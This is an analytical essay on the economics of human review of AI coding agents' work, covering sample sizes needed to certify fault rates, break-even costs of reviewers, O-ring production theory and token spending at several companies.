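Better agents don't reduce the cost of review until the team knows they are better. To be 95% sure that fewer than 0.2% of changes are faulty, a team has to read about 1,500 random changes and find no faults. If its reviewers miss 40% of faults, it has to read about 2,500, which costs $125,000 at $50 per change.

An agent that only just meets the standard will probably fail this test. Even if its true fault rate were 0.1%, half the permitted rate, it would have only a 22% chance of producing 1,500 clean changes in a row. A team can allow a few faults and take a larger sample, but that takes more work. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives how many expert evaluations are enough to certify automated work. It finds that the number grows with the inverse square of the margin between the standard and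 the actual error rate, so halving the margin quadruples the number of evaluations.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that human checking must grow in proportion to agents' output unless people trust the agents, and that the experience needed to learn how far to trust them also grows in proportion to output. The argument seems too strong for a stable pipeline, because a random sample of 2,500 changes is as informative about 100,000 changes as about 10,000. But teams keep switching models and taking on new kinds of work, which makes old samples weaker evidence.

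### Costs outside the formula

Without a reviewer, a team needs better tests and scenarios, and somebody has to maintain them. Suppose this upkeep costs $30,000 a month. Reviewing one of the shop's ordinary changes costs $50 and prevents $6 of losses, so the shop saves $44 each time it skips a review. It needs about 680 changes a month to cover the upkeep. A team that merged 931 changes a month, as Twill did in November, would save money, but one that merged 31, as Twill did in April, would lose almost $29,000.

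Waiting for a reviewer also costs money. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 changes that people and five commercial agents proposed on GitHub up to July 2025. Changes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. If a change is worth $100 a day to the company, that wait costs about $50 and doubles the break-even loss to $8,300. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), teams on GitHub review agents' changes less often than changes made by people, but the gap is closing. People have therefore been reading a growing share of agents' work, at least in public projects.

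A review can be useful even if it finds nothing, because the reviewer learns the code. Suppose one in 1,000 changes causes an outage, an outage costs $10,000 an hour, and a team familiar with the code ends it two hours sooner. Familiarity is then worth $20 a change, which lowers the break-even loss from $4,200 to $2,500.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) add that people become experts by doing routine work, so a company that gives all such work to agents trains no new reviewers. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". It may not hurt a single company, which can hire experts trained elsewhere, but that stops working if every company gives its routine work to agents.

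The company may also bear only part of the loss. If a fault costs the shop $2,000 in refunds and its customers $40,000, the total is ten times the break-even point, but the shop still saves money by skipping the review. Catalini and colleagues call unverified deployment "privately rational" in such cases. They want liability rules that make companies pay for the harm, and they expect a market for insuring agents' work to develop. An insurer that charged more for code no one had read would give the company a reason to keep the reviewer.

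### Why the last task is different

The break-even formula covers one change and one reviewer, but the value of a person's work also depends on how well everyone else does theirs. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded because seals called O-rings malfunctioned in the cold, although thousands of other components worked. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product. A step's quality is the average share of the product's full value that survives it, and the qualities multiply, as yields do on a factory line. Adding workers doesn't make up for low quality in this model, just as a restaurant can't make up for a mediocre chef by hiring a second mediocre one.

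Improving one step is therefore worth more when the others are good. For example, raising the quality of one of ten steps from 90% to 99% adds 3.5% of the product's full value if the other nine are at 90%, and 8.2% if they are at 99%.

This is consistent with the break-even formula, in which better agents make a reviewer less useful, because the two apply to different jobs. A reviewer corrects agents' faults and has less to do as faults become rare. The person who decides what the shop needs does a separate step, and a mistake there wastes better work as agents improve.

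Kremer also shows that when a product passes through stages, the most reliable workers belong at the end, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure before Rembrandt painted the face and hands. In a software pipeline, spoiling a finished change hardly matters because code is so cheap to produce. The stronger reason to be careful at the end is that a bad release can damage the live product and its customers' data.

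Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the theory to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. An invented example shows how much this matters. A programmer spends four hours a day writing code and four checking it, and does each at 80% quality, so the product keeps 64% of its full value. With all eight hours for checking, the programmer would reach 95%. An agent that writes at only 75% then raises the result to

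0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 71%

although it writes worse than the programmer did. But if an equally good agent also takes over the checking, the result falls to 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 56%. The agent that took over the writing needed a quality of only 68% to be an improvement, whereas one that takes over the checking needs 95% to match the programmer.

Removing the programmer also saves a wage, whereas automating only the writing does not. Suppose the programmer costs $600 a day, and ignore the agent's cost. The checking agent then needs a quality of 87% to justify removing the programmer if a perfect day's work is worth $10,000, but only 55% if it is worth $2,000. So removing the last person pays at a much lower agent quality when the work is less valuable.

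Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the return on automating the others, so a company may have to automate several at once or none, even though machines improve gradually. AT&T, the American telephone company, is an extreme example. Inventors had mechanical call switching in the 1880s, but AT&T didn't start replacing its operators until the late 1910s and took decades to finish. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute the delay to the ties between the operators' work and nearly everything else AT&T did.

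It can also pay to remove a person who is still better than the machine. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that giving that person's step to AI can be a company's best choice if AI also does the steps around it. One likely reason is that handovers take time. If a person improves a step by $10, but taking over the work and handing it back costs $15, the company should leave the step to the agent. The paper also finds that, in practice, AI is more likely to do a step when it does the neighbouring ones. A review gate between an agent and an automatic release is an isolated human step of this kind, so the review has to be worth more than the interruption it causes.

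### Cheap code and expensive checking

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, but only about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games but not programming. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which includes software engineering, estimates that costs fall 5- to 10-fold each year.

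People's time does not get cheaper in this way. If an agent uses $20 of tokens on a change that needs a $50 review, the review is 71% of the cost. A year later, at Roodman and Bye's rate, the same tokens cost $1.54. The total has fallen by only about a quarter, and the review is now 97% of it, so a team that wants to cut costs further has little left to cut except the reviewer.

Catalini and colleagues build their whole theory on this difference. Computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task, while human time limits how cheaply anyone can verify the result. They divide work into four zones, to which I have added examples:

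| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial": converting an old program | "Runaway risk": a large new product from a loose description |
| Hard to automate | "Human artisan": fitting a car's wiring | "Pure tacit": choosing what a company should make next |

Catalini and colleagues expect the runaway risk zone to grow, because agents' abilities are improving faster than people's capacity to check them. They also warn that having AI verify AI creates false confidence, and the tests of AI reviewers support that warning. Growth in the risk zone is plausible for work only a person can judge. But an automatic comparison between a converted program and the original uses no reviewer's time, and it gets cheaper as computing does. Engineers who build such checks move work into the safe zone. The warning about false confidence doesn't apply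 to these checks, because they compare results with known answers.

Removing the reviewer may also save very little. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue that the automation most likely to harm workers is "so-so" automation, which replaces people while hardly raising productivity. Automation that greatly raises productivity also takes jobs, but it makes products so much cheaper that people can spend the savings on other things, which creates work elsewhere. A team that replaces a $50 review with $45 of extra tests, tokens and repairs removes the reviewer's job but saves only $5 per review. General Motors did worse, by Lutz's account, because it replaced hourly workers with technicians who cost more.

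### What have companies got for their money?

The best measurements come from teams whose engineers work with agents, not from dark pipelines. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at JetBrains for five weeks and compared each engineer's token use with their number of commits (saved changes to the code). When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, commits rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th.

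The rest of the money wasn't necessarily wasted. In a separate survey at the company, 89% of the cases technical staff described involved using agents for something other than writing code, such as research or planning. Commits also vary in size and value, and because the engineers chose how much to use the agents, the study can't establish cause and effect. JetBrains sells tools for developers, but this result is unlikely to help it sell them.

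Agarwal and colleagues also cite a company that told its engineers to double the number of changes they merged. Output rose 2.09-fold, while spending on AI rose at least 20-fold. That sounds terrible, but whether it paid depends on how much the company was spending at the start. Suppose an engineer costs $15,000 a month and merges 20 changes:

| Tokens per engineer at the start | Cost per change before | Cost per change after |
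|---|---|---|
| $100 a month | $755 | $407 |
| $1,000 a month | $800 | $837 |

The company nearly halves its cost per change with the smaller starting bill but loses money with the larger one. Both calculations also assume that the extra changes are as good as the old ones.

Uber has probably passed the stage when tokens were cheap. It spent its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said the link between token spending and new features "is not there yet". Huxiu's *Uber工程师过度使用AI编程工具导致4个月耗尽全年预算* (2026) puts the cost at $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. If an engineer earns $15,000 a month and spends 10–15% of their hours on review, that review costs $1,500 to $2,250, so tokens and review may now cost Uber similar amounts.

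Token prices explain only part of these bills. In one comparison that Agarwal and colleagues cite, the cost of a finished feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses with the same model, feature and review gate. In another, researchers removed 38.4% of the tokens that tools returned to an agent, but the bill rose by 6.8% because the agent took extra turns to look for what was missing.

None of these figures includes losses from faults that reached users, so they can't show whether removing the reviewer would have paid. StrongDM, which did remove its reviewers, published a suggested token budget but no figures for these losses.

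### What a team can undo

General Motors could not get back the money it had spent on equipment when it closed Vanguard, its lights-out axle plant. A software team that is buying too many tokens can buy fewer. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta, Uber and AT&T had capped their employees' use of AI by June 2026. The Information's *Cognition’s Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* reports that large companies are sending only their hardest requests to the most expensive models. Cohen (2026) argues against such caps in *Our AI agent experience*, because a company can recover from overspending by the next quarter but not from being left behind.

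Falling prices weaken that argument for work that can wait. If agents could convert an old program for $130,000 today and for $10,000 in a year, the company should start now only if having the new program a year earlier is worth more than $120,000. Companies' total AI bills may still rise, because they use more AI as it gets cheaper and keep moving to newer models. *'Token discipline will not emerge through developer choice alone'* (Hale, 2026) reports a forecast that AI coding will cost more than developers' salaries by 2028.

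Cohen's point about recovery applies to tokens, but not to everything a company gives up when it stops reading code. Engineers who leave take their knowledge with them, and their replacements have to learn a program that nobody has read. Reading a million lines would take 2,500 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $250,000, not including the cost of fixing any faults.
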